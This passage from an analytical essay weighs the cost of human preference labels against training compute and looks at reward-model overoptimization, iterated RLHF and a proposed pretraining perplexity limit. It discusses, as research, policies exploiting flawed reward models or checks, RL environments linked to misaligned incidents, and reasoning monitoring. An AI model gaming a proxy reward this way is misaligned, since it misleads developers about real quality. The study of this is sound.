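In 2022, more reinforcement learning on a chatbot usually meant more optimization against a learned preference model. Lambert's history of post-training recipes shows how that changed.

| Period | Example | Order of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | InstructGPT | Human demonstrations, then a reward model trained on human comparisons, then PPO against it |
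| 2024 | Llama 3, Tülu 3 | The InstructGPT stages with further stages added, including RL on verifiable rewards |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Supervised training on reasoning, then RL on reasoning, then supervised training on selected responses, then a final round of RL |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | Shared supervised training, then separate specialist models, then one student that learns from all of them |

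In the InstructGPT recipe, PPO against the reward model is the only reinforcement learning, and it comes last. By 2025, large-scale RL for reasoning had become the centre of the recipe, and preference training was one part among several. Lambert describes a typical modern sequence as many rounds in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model or a language model evaluates them, and DPO, PPO or selection of the best responses updates the policy. The reward model in a round is fixed unless that round also includes new labels.

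The 2026 recipe uses multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer trains specialist models in different domains, and a student model writes its own responses and learns to match what the relevant specialist would have written. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra also use this method, and according to Lambert, so do the latest GPT models. The developer can then apply a preference reward to a single specialist and retrain it without changing the others, but the student will copy any bad habit that specialist has picked up. Each specialist needs its own RL run, so the recipe also gives developers many more runs in which to use any compute they save.

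Many tasks have neither a unit test nor a known answer. Lambert says that modern RL environments (the tasks and scoring rules a policy trains on) rely heavily on language models to grade these tasks. A grader that follows a written rubric needs no preference labels, but it can still be a fixed judge, and the medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* overoptimized against one. If a developer spends its savings on rubrics instead of preference models, the optimization pressure shifts from its old labels to the grader.

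Long tasks use a lot of compute whatever the reward. Lambert reproduces Microsoft AI's figures on a million responses from one day of a production run. A turn here is one exchange between the model and its tools or environment.

| Type of problem | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
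| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Instruction following is the closest of these to ordinary chat. One software task takes as long as 46 instruction-following responses, so in a run with equal numbers of the two, instruction following would take about 2% of the time. Time is only a rough guide to compute, because medians hide the longest tasks and some of the time is spent waiting for tools. But with a gap this wide, it is doubtful that money limits preference training on short answers at a large lab. If those steps are a few percent of the bill, halving their price saves little, and the developer probably stops for some other reason, such as an evaluation. For a small team whose whole project is preference training, cheaper steps mean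 a longer run unless the team has another stopping rule.

### A smaller share can still be more training

None of this shows that large developers optimize less against preference models than they used to. Suppose that in early 2024 preference optimization took up all of the 5% that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on post-training. With post-training at 55%, preference optimization would need only 9% of post-training to use as much compute as before, even if the labs' total had not grown. If the total grew by 80%, as OpenAI's R&D spending did between 2024 and 2025, 5% of post-training would be enough.

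Compute doesn't directly determine the number of training steps either, because longer responses and larger policies increase the compute needed per step, while the methods in the previous section reduce it. To know how strongly a developer optimizes against a preference model, we would need the number of steps, the strength of the KL penalty and the stopping rule. The compute totals for OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai don't provide any of this information, and neither does the order of the training stages.

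The hypothesis that developers put the savings into preference optimization is therefore unproven but not refuted. Among the other uses, the evidence is strongest for experiments, because two of the developers disclosed their own R&D spending. It is fairly strong for RL on reasoning and software tasks, because the published recipes agree with the compute estimates. If SemiAnalysis is right that the share of compute left after training has not fallen, compute for serving has grown at least as fast as the labs' total, although that share also includes other work. The evidence for larger models is mixed, given GPT-5 and what Anthropic disclosed.

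Some compute also goes to safety work. According to Lambert, after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' written reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as running the models. A developer can use compute saved on generation for this monitoring without taking any extra training steps.

### How a model of three stages divides a budget

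In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) asked how a developer should divide compute between pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL. They used networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. In pretraining, a linear network trains on N unlabelled D-dimensional examples and learns which directions carry useful signal. In supervised fine-tuning, a single-layer network makes yes-or-no decisions and updates whenever its answer differs from the label, though some labels are wrong. In RL, the same network makes T decisions in a row and receives a reward only if all are right.

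If a reward requires T decisions to all be right, and each is right with probability P, the reward arrives with probability P^T. When T is 6, a network that guesses, and so is right half the time, is rewarded on 1.6% of its attempts, while a network that is right 90% of the time is rewarded on 53%. RL therefore learns very slowly at first, and some supervised training beforehand lets it skip that slow stage. The researchers saw the same effect when they trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, on school mathematics problems.

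The budget B has to satisfy

5Mα + T(s + r) ≤ B

Here α is N/D, M is the number of pretraining updates, and s and r are the lengths of supervised fine-tuning and RL. If M is 1,000, T is 6 and the budget is 50,000, choosing α = 4 uses 20,000 of the budget. The remaining 30,000 allows 5,000 units of time for supervised fine-tuning and RL combined.

Patel and colleagues searched for the best way to divide compute among pretraining, supervised training and RL. Pretraining took the largest share at every budget they show, while RL's best share first rose with the budget and then fell. At small budgets, supervised training takes less compute than RL to get past the stage where rewards are rare. As the budget grows, RL becomes more attractive because its reward contains no errors. Its share probably falls later because, as they also found, longer supervised training also raises the accuracy RL eventually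 reaches.

The amount of RL can grow even as its share of the budget falls. If the best share fell from 30% to 20% while the budget doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, RL would still grow from 15,000 to 20,000. Reducing the compute needed for each RL step also has a different effect from increasing the total budget. In this model, an attempt uses the same amount of the budget in supervised training as in RL, and the researchers kept that ratio fixed when they changed the total. If RL alone needed less compute per attempt, its best length could well increase, even at budgets where its share would decline if the total grew.

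The model's emphasis on pretraining seems to conflict with the 7% that SemiAnalysis estimates for late 2026. This may be partly because the model includes a new pretraining run for every network, whereas a lab can pretrain once and build several products on the result. The labs' totals also include experiments, which the model leaves out.

The recommendations apply only weakly to preference optimization, because the RL reward in this model is always correct. That is why more errors in the supervised labels make RL more attractive. With a learned preference model, label errors would also enter the RL reward, and RL's advantage could disappear. The researchers also leave out the cost of obtaining labels, even though labels are the scarce resource for the team with 100,000 of them.

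They did test an over-generous reward, given when at least a minimum number of the T decisions are right. If 8 out of 10 are enough, accuracy at first improves 36 times as fast as when all 10 must be right. Later, the error shrinks only with the inverse square root of the logarithm of training time, so halving it requires the logarithm to quadruple. In this setting, a flawed reward slows progress almost to a stop but doesn't reverse it. The flaw is a harmless kind, though, because a perfect network still gets the reward every time and no wrong answer scores higher than a right one.

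### A limit on pretraining and the push towards RL

Regulation or an agreement between labs could also change where compute goes. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Labs would agree not to train models that predict text better than a set limit until the labs had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

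Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the loss does not depend on RL at all. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind the objection. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

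Kaplan also warns that labs could deliberately worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to get more out of RL. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the RL argument, Kaplan thinks RL may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds, from the same reply, that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

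The incentive is real, but it may have less to do with compute than the argument suggests. If pretraining takes 7% of the two labs' compute, moving all of it to post-training would raise post-training's share from 55% to 62%, an increase of about an eighth. Most of the added pressure would have to come from researchers' time and attention, or from future chips that the labs would otherwise have used for pretraining.

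RL and other methods outside pretraining already account for much of the progress in AI. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity. Their benchmark scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the leading labs' private models behave the same way, but if they do, a limit on pretraining perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the limit because they think this possibility makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful.

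More RL of this kind would not necessarily put more pressure on old preference labels. The environments that worry Kaplan include tasks that are scored by automatic checks, without a reward model. A flawed check is still a fixed proxy, and a longer run gives the policy more chances to find the flaw. But engineers who discover the flaw can often rewrite the check and start again, whereas the team with 100,000 labels would have to go back to its labellers.

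## What does feedback cost compared with compute?

For a small policy trained with DPO, a human preference label costs thousands of times as much as the compute to train on it. The gap closes when the policy has to generate new responses, and the largest developers spend far more on compute than on human data. Cheaper training therefore frees almost no money for labels at a small team but a lot at a large lab.

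### The price of one label

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 per example. They timed their own training runs and used current cloud rates to calculate compute costs, which ranged from $0.00002 per example for supervised fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model to $0.0003 for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model.

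At the higher figure, the team with 100,000 labels pays $30 to train on all of them once. The labels would cost $67,000 at $0.67 each, a price for human comparisons that *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) takes from an earlier study. If better software halves the cost of training, the team saves $15, enough to buy 22 more labels.

The comparison leaves out the search for good settings, which can take many runs. But even a thousand DPO runs on 15,000 examples would cost only $4,500 at this rate, less than half the price of the labels. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning on fresh responses, a much larger omission because generating those responses takes most of the computation. Zhu and Kang give the training cost of two such runs in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. The runs produced MiniMax-M1, a large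 reasoning model, and SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Zhu and Kang assume a person would charge $100 to produce each example, but the last column of the table uses the $0.67 price.

| Run | Training compute | Examples | Compute per example | Data at $100 each | Data at $0.67 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | 140,000 | $3.57 | $14 million | $94,000 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | 600 | $0.60 | $60,000 | $402 |

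At $100 per example, data costs 28 times as much as compute for MiniMax-M1 and 167 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. At $0.67 per example, compute costs five times as much as data for MiniMax-M1 and about the same as data for SkyRL-SQL. Both runs trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, but replacing the check with a reward model would not make generation cheaper. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than compute if their $100 price were ten times too high, but for a simple preference label it is about 150 times too high.

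Experts charge much more than $0.67. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, gives a median of $90 an hour in early December 2026 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

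The price of a label also depends on how long it takes and on the vendor's share. Mercor, a large vendor of human data, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). If a scientist on $90 an hour takes ten minutes to compare two answers, the scientist earns $15 and, at Mercor's split, the developer pays about $22.50. At that price, 100,000 labels cost $2.25 million. On the same terms, $100 buys 44 minutes of the scientist's time, which is reasonable for writing a hard problem and its solution but far too long for choosing between two short chat answers.

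### Six weeks and half a million dollars

Developers usually buy labels under contract, so it is harder to spend a small saving on more labels. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000, with the vendor delivering labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks go to calibration, and the team throws out more of the early batches than of the later ones because of quality problems. The team hopes the labels will be visibly improving the model by week four or five.

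If a team discards two of six equal batches, each usable label costs 50% more than the contract price per label. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a final model. Small buyers also have less bargaining power, because vendors favour large accounts and well-known brands. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action.

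Timing is a separate problem. Vendors schedule their workers much as labs schedule jobs on a computing cluster, so developers have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team that decides it wants the labels a month later can't always postpone them. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an earlier essay by Lambert, describes such a case at Hugging Face. The team had bought six weeks of labels on its own models' responses but wasn't ready to use them to improve the models. In the last weeks it had to keep collecting labels for model versions it had little confidence in.

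Faster training doesn't make new labels arrive sooner. Suppose a new batch arrives every seven days and a training run takes four. If a faster method cuts the run to two days, the team has five days left before the next batch instead of three. In that time, it can run experiments, leave the chips idle, or continue training against the same reward model. So even a developer that buys labels regularly can put more optimization pressure on each version of its reward model.

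### Did labelling cost three times as much as training?

Zhu and Kang also estimate the cost of labelling for the whole industry. They added up the 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and compared the total with the cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling total was about 3.1 times the training cost.

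The revenue total includes data that developers used in experiments or never used, while the compute total covers only the final run of each released model. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took between 10% and 23% of research and development (R&D) compute. If the same was true of the developers Zhu and Kang counted, labelling cost 0.3 to 0.7 times as much as all their R&D compute.

The ratio also depends on which models are counted. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it in 2025, so the estimate leaves it out. Epoch AI gives ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the hourly price per chip, and their midpoints (63,000 chips for 122 days at $2.12 an hour) imply a cost of about $390 million. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If all the vendors together took in $2 billion, a ratio of 3.1 implies that the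 runs Zhu and Kang counted cost about $645 million. Adding GPT-4.5 would then lower the ratio to 1.9.

Vendor revenue also covers much more than preference labels. Interconnects divides human data for language models into instructions, preferences and evaluations, and Scale AI had a separate subsidiary for vision data. Some of the revenue came from customers other than the developers in the comparison. The estimate suggests that human data was a large expense compared with a final training run, but it is no evidence that preference labels cost more than the compute used to optimize against them.

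Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, and compute costs by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, which started from almost nothing, and don't expect it to continue. Dividing Scale AI's revenue alone by 88 gives about $10 million, which is too little for the whole market in 2023, so the factor is probably an average of individual companies' growth.

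Kandpal and Raffel (2025) make a similar-sounding claim about pretraining text, rather than feedback, in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. They calculate that paying people $3.85 an hour to rewrite that text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Developers mostly take the text from the internet for free, so the figure supports an argument about what they owe its writers and doesn't measure what they spend.

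### Human data in 2026

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子, and about 91% of it, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that OpenAI had projected that it might spend $19 billion on training in 2026, which is $9.5 billion over six months. Mercor's revenue from all of these developers was about 6% of that six-month figure for OpenAI alone.

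Spending on feedback is rising relative to spending on compute. Mercor's chief executive says the company's annualized revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). At the new rate, foundation model developers would pay Mercor about $1.8 billion a year, nearly 10% of OpenAI's projected training cost. Total spending on human data is higher, because Scale AI, Surge AI and others sell to the same labs, but it would take about ten companies of Mercor's size to match OpenAI's training budget alone.

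Only part of this money pays for preference labels. Mercor's experts also write tasks and the rubrics for scoring them, and Mercor bought Deeptune for its copies of workplace software, in which AI agents practise. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes the business as evaluation, post-training and practice environments for labs and other companies. Foody also says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so some of what customers pay for human data goes to compute.

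Cost is therefore unlikely to keep a large lab from buying more preference labels. Half of OpenAI's projected training cost is almost five times Mercor's annualized revenue. The supply of good experts, the delay and the declining value of each additional label are more plausible limits. In an earlier essay, from 2024, Lambert described human data as cheap next to graphics processors and predicted that companies would buy processors instead of data wherever they could.

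### What a saving should buy

In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, the gain depends on the smaller of two quantities, the policy's divergence K and the logarithm of the number of labels, so increasing only the larger one adds nothing. Economists call goods that work this way complements. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of both, so cheaper optimization should increase the demand for labels.

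How much it increases depends on what the team spends on each. Let q be the training cost of one more nat of drift, c the price of a label and M the number of labels. As before, p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. A team that always buys just enough labels to support its drift faces a cost per extra nat of

q + c × (1 + 2pM) / 2p

With p at 0.001 and 100,000 labels at $0.67 each, the second term is about $67,000. Suppose the team had chosen its drift and number of labels so that one more nat was worth exactly this cost, and q then halves. The table shows how many labels the team should have after that change.

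| Training's share of the cost of extra drift | Labels before | Labels after training costs halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 100,500 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 144,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 437,000 |

Cheaper training hardly changes how many labels a small team running DPO should buy, because labels make up nearly all of its cost. If generating long responses dominates the cost, the same saving justifies buying several times as many labels.

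Mercor grew while reinforcement learning was expanding, which fits this reasoning but is weak evidence for it. The labs had many other reasons to buy expert work, and much of what they bought was tasks and environments.

### Three buyers

The formula shows what a team should buy if it knows the true quality of its policy and can get labels when it wants them. Real teams may lack that knowledge or that access. The inference below is based on the formula and the 2022 measurements, not on observations of how developers behave.

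Three teams each have 100,000 labels, with p at 0.001, so each team's labels support 5.3 nats of drift. Each team has been spending $100,000 on a PPO run that has no KL penalty and ends at 4 nats. The cost of a training step then halves. Drift grows with the square of the number of steps.

| Team | New spending | Training steps | New labels | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures true quality and can buy labels | $100,000 | 1.20 times as many | 60,000 | 5.8 nats |
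| Measures true quality but can't get labels in time | $58,000 | 1.15 times as many | 0 | 5.3 nats |
| Watches only proxy reward | $100,000 | 2 times as many | 0 | 16 nats |

The team that can buy labels splits its budget to keep its drift matched to its labels, spending about $60,000 on training and $40,000 on labels. It optimizes harder against its reward model than before, but it trains that model on more labels, and its maximum gain rises from 2.83 to 3.40 standard deviations of gold reward.

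The team that can't get labels in time, perhaps because its vendor has no mathematicians free for two months, trains until true quality stops improving. Its ceiling rises to 3.26. More training steps wouldn't help, so it keeps $42,000 for something else.

The team that watches only proxy reward sees the score rise with every step, so it puts the whole saving into more steps and ends at 16 nats, three times what its labels support. If gold reward peaks at 5.3 nats and follows the 2022 law for reinforcement learning, this team had 99% of the possible gain before training got cheaper and has 78% afterwards. New labels may even look harmful to the team, because a reward model retrained on them would probably give lower scores to the responses that exploited the old one.

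All three teams trained longer because steps were cheaper, but only the team that watched proxy reward spent too much on them. The team that couldn't buy any labels stopped in time, so a shortage of labels wasn't enough to cause the damage.

The exact numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on a guessed value of p and on the 2022 law. The difference in behaviour depends only on whether a team can tell that quality has stopped improving.

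### Buying labels or stopping earlier

The value of each additional label falls steeply. With p at 0.001, the 100,000th label adds about a thirteenth as much to the ceiling as the 10,000th. Doubling from 100,000 labels to 200,000 costs $67,000 and raises the ceiling by 0.21 standard deviations. Doubling again to 400,000 costs $134,000 and raises it by 0.19.

So even a team that can buy labels may be better off saving the money. In the example, buying $40,000 of labels and training further to match them added 0.14 standard deviations over the result of the team with no new labels. But at the expert price of $22.50 per label, the $42,000 saving would buy fewer than 1,900 labels and raise the ceiling by less than 0.01. A team facing that price should stop at 5.3 nats, even if the vendor can deliver the labels.

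A team that trains too long can gain far more by stopping at the right point than by adding labels. Under the 2022 law, a run of twice the best length loses 39% of the gain. Stopping at the peak avoids that loss and halves the training bill, while doubling the labels adds only 6%.

The team has to measure true quality to find the peak, but this takes relatively few labels. If labellers compare 1,000 pairs of responses, each with one from the policy and one from the reference policy, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Evaluating ten checkpoints this way costs $6,700 at $0.67 per comparison, a tenth of the price of doubling the training labels. With experts it costs $225,000, so a team might evaluate fewer checkpoints or use fewer comparisons. If a team has been watching only proxy reward, the first few thousand new labels are probably more useful for measuring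 the policy than for training the reward model.

### Dividing the money between answers and comparisons

A labelling budget can also buy demonstrations, which are complete answers for the policy to imitate in supervised fine-tuning. Raghavendra and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs, using 100 to 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, putting more of the money into preferences usually worked better, often with three preference pairs for every demonstration.

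Dropping demonstrations entirely hurt results, especially in mathematics. Before training, the model often answered in a word or phrase. Because DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model, preference pairs alone couldn't teach it to reason step by step in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations solved this and improved results on analytical tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

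A better split can save a lot of labels. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. But Wang and colleagues found that the exact split matters little. For most tasks, splits across 55 to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. They suggest trying five splits on the smallest model of a family and using the middle of the range that works. In their tests, this came within 5% of the larger model's best result in 94% of cases.

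The two findings are compatible because returns to data diminish quickly. If quadrupling the dataset improves a model by only a few percent, a split that makes the model a few percent worse can waste three-quarters of the labels. Neither study varied how hard the policy trained on each mixture, so neither shows whether cheaper optimization should change the split.

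## How much does fresh feedback help?

A team can also spread its labelling over several rounds, each time labelling the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model on them. In experiments, this prevents much of the collapse in gold reward that follows long optimization, although each extra round helps less. It helps only to the extent that the labels reflect what people want, and user ratings, the easiest feedback to refresh, can reflect this poorly.

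### A formula for k rounds

Iterated RLHF repeats three steps: collect labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and optimize again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law for reinforcement learning implies for this procedure. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, each with a newly trained reward model. Each round covers d/k and gains

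(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up the k rounds gives

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With a single reward model, k is 1 and the last term is zero, so refreshing adds βd log k. Refreshing doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

The gold reward peaks where α − β log d + β log k equals β, so the best distance is

d = k × exp(α/β − 1)

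The best distance with k rounds of fresh feedback is k times the best distance for one reward model. The gold reward at the peak is still βd, as before, so the peak gain is also k times as large. In runs without a KL penalty, distance grew roughly in proportion to steps, so a team that doubles its steps needs about twice as many rounds to stay at the peak.

The table gives the gold reward as a share of the best gain from a single round.

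| Length of the whole run (single-round peak = 1) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 169% | 239% |
| 2 | 61% | 200% | 339% |
| 4 | −155% | 123% | 400% |

If a team that used to stop at the peak doubles its run, it loses 39% of its gain if it keeps the old reward model, but doubles its gain if it refreshes the model once halfway through.

These numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that α and β stay the same in every round, so the fourth reward model has to work as well for the fourth policy as the first did for the reference policy, which probably takes a similar number of new labels each round. The second is that distances add up across rounds, which is true only if the policy keeps moving in the same direction. If it moves 3 units (9 nats) in each of two rounds, the total is then 6 units (36 nats). If the second move is unrelated to the first, the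 divergences may add instead, giving 18 nats (4.2 units), in which case the formula overstates the drift.

Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds. For a fixed distance, βd log k grows without limit as k increases, so splitting a run into ever shorter rounds would seem to produce unlimited quality. This absurd result comes from the law's infinite slope at d = 0. A peak gain that grows in proportion to k also seems inconsistent with the ceiling of Aouad and colleagues. With p at 0.001, increasing the number of labels from 100,000 to 400,000 raises their ceiling by 12%, whereas in the refresh formula four rounds of 100,000 labels quadruple the peak gain. Their ceiling applies only to labels chosen in advance, so refreshed labels might beat it, but gains are very unlikely to keep growing in proportion to k.

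### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of fresh feedback. A judge model with 7 billion parameters replaced the labellers, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the judge compared two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model on the results and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

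Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 labels, or 1,000 drawn from all the rounds, worked less well but still far better than stopping after one round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward of first-round policies fell below zero, while that of fourth-round policies stayed above zero with all three methods.

The configuration that used only the latest labels gives the cleanest evidence that freshness helps, because its reward model had no more labels than the first-round one. However, it was run with only four seeds, while the others had eight. The additional benefit of pooling is harder to interpret. By the fourth round the pool held 4,000 comparisons, and in the 2022 experiments, reward models with fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having more labels, regardless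 of how fresh they were. The researchers didn't include a run with 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses, which would have settled this.

Gains began to level off after three rounds, but the refresh formula predicts the same gain from every round. Some overoptimization also remained. Even in the last round, the spread of proxy rewards diverged from that of gold rewards once the policy had moved far from the reference policy.

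The formula also assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, which was the worst starting point in the experiment. Policies that had overoptimized did not recover when given a better reward model, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had left the policies' responses too uniform for further optimization to work. Starting each round from a blend of earlier policies' weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover. Restarting every round from the reference policy was the most reliable method.

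With restarts, distances don't accumulate, so the formula doesn't describe the procedure that worked best. The experiment also wasn't a fair test of the formula, because the formula's best plan ends each round at that round's peak, and 6,000 steps could take a policy well past it. New labels evidently help more before quality has fallen than afterwards, unless the team discards the damaged policy.

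Restarting from the reference policy each round also gives a team a fairly safe way to use cheap training steps. Four rounds of 6,000 steps total 24,000, but the final policy is only 6,000 steps from the reference policy. If the price of a step falls by three-quarters, the team can run all four rounds for what one used to cost and pay extra only for the labels.

### Choosing which pairs to label

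In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind shortened the rounds to 64 labels each. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts and compared four methods. The choices came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. For each pair, the simulator computed a Bradley-Terry probability and used it to draw a choice at random.

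| Method | Responses that the simulator compares | How training proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | One reward model, then one policy run |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, replaced every 25,600 labels | Reward model and policy start again each time, on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy's, in random pairs | Both models change a little after every 64 labels |
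| Information-directed | The current policy's, in the pairs that leave the reward model least certain | As in the online method, with an added model of uncertainty |

All four methods use the same training signal for a response: the reward model's estimate of the probability that it beats a rival, minus one half. If the estimate is 0.6, the response gets +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1. A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. This slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it can drift in total, because the average moves too.

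Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every signal. If the nudge were 0.02, for example, the two signals above would become +0.12 and −0.08, so training would encourage the better response slightly more than it discouraged the worse one. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and the team could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, but both options gave lower win rates.

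The information-directed method also estimates where the reward model is uncertain. It does this with an epistemic neural network, which attaches 100 small networks with different random starting weights to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. These networks tend to make similar predictions where the labels already determine the answer and different predictions elsewhere.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The method requests a label for the pair on which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most. If every network predicts 0.5, a toss-up, the variance is zero and a label would add little. If half of them predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a label is evidence against one of the two groups. In one example, the prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative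 pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. The win rate is the probability the simulator assigns to the trained model's response being preferred to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

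Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of a thousand times, which they did not measure. They fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and then extended the curves. At a million labels, the information-directed method matches offline training on a billion. This takes the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The two gains together imply that the equivalent number of offline labels grows roughly as the number of online labels to the power 2.2. If the power were 1.8, a million labels would match about 230 million offline ones, and the projected gain would shrink from a thousandfold to 230-fold. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore matter a great deal.

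The tenfold gain is more solid, but it is relative to offline training, a weak alternative that never collects labels on the improved policy. Large developers were already refreshing their labels in 2022 and 2023. The periodic method did much better than offline training in this experiment, so a developer that already refreshes its labels would gain less than tenfold. Because the simulator both supplied the choices and judged the results, the win rates measure how fast each method learns the simulator's preferences. Human labellers may find the most informative pairs harder to judge.

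A plausible but poor rule for choosing pairs can waste most of the labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies algorithms that favour responses whose reward is uncertain and might be high. In its example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. An existing algorithm can keep comparing the two bad responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, it stays at least half a point below the best policy for exp(r/β)/2 comparisons, where r is the maximum reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With r at 1 and β at 0.1, that is about 11,000 labels. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential waste. Their proof covers a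 fixed list of responses with no prompts, and they report no experiments.

### What ten times the label efficiency is worth

A tenfold gain in label efficiency could offset a tenfold fall in the price of sampling. Suppose the team's 100,000 labels were as informative as a million. With p at 0.001, the divergence that the labels support would rise from 5.3 to 7.6 nats, and the matching n in best-of-n would rise about tenfold, from 545 to about 5,400.

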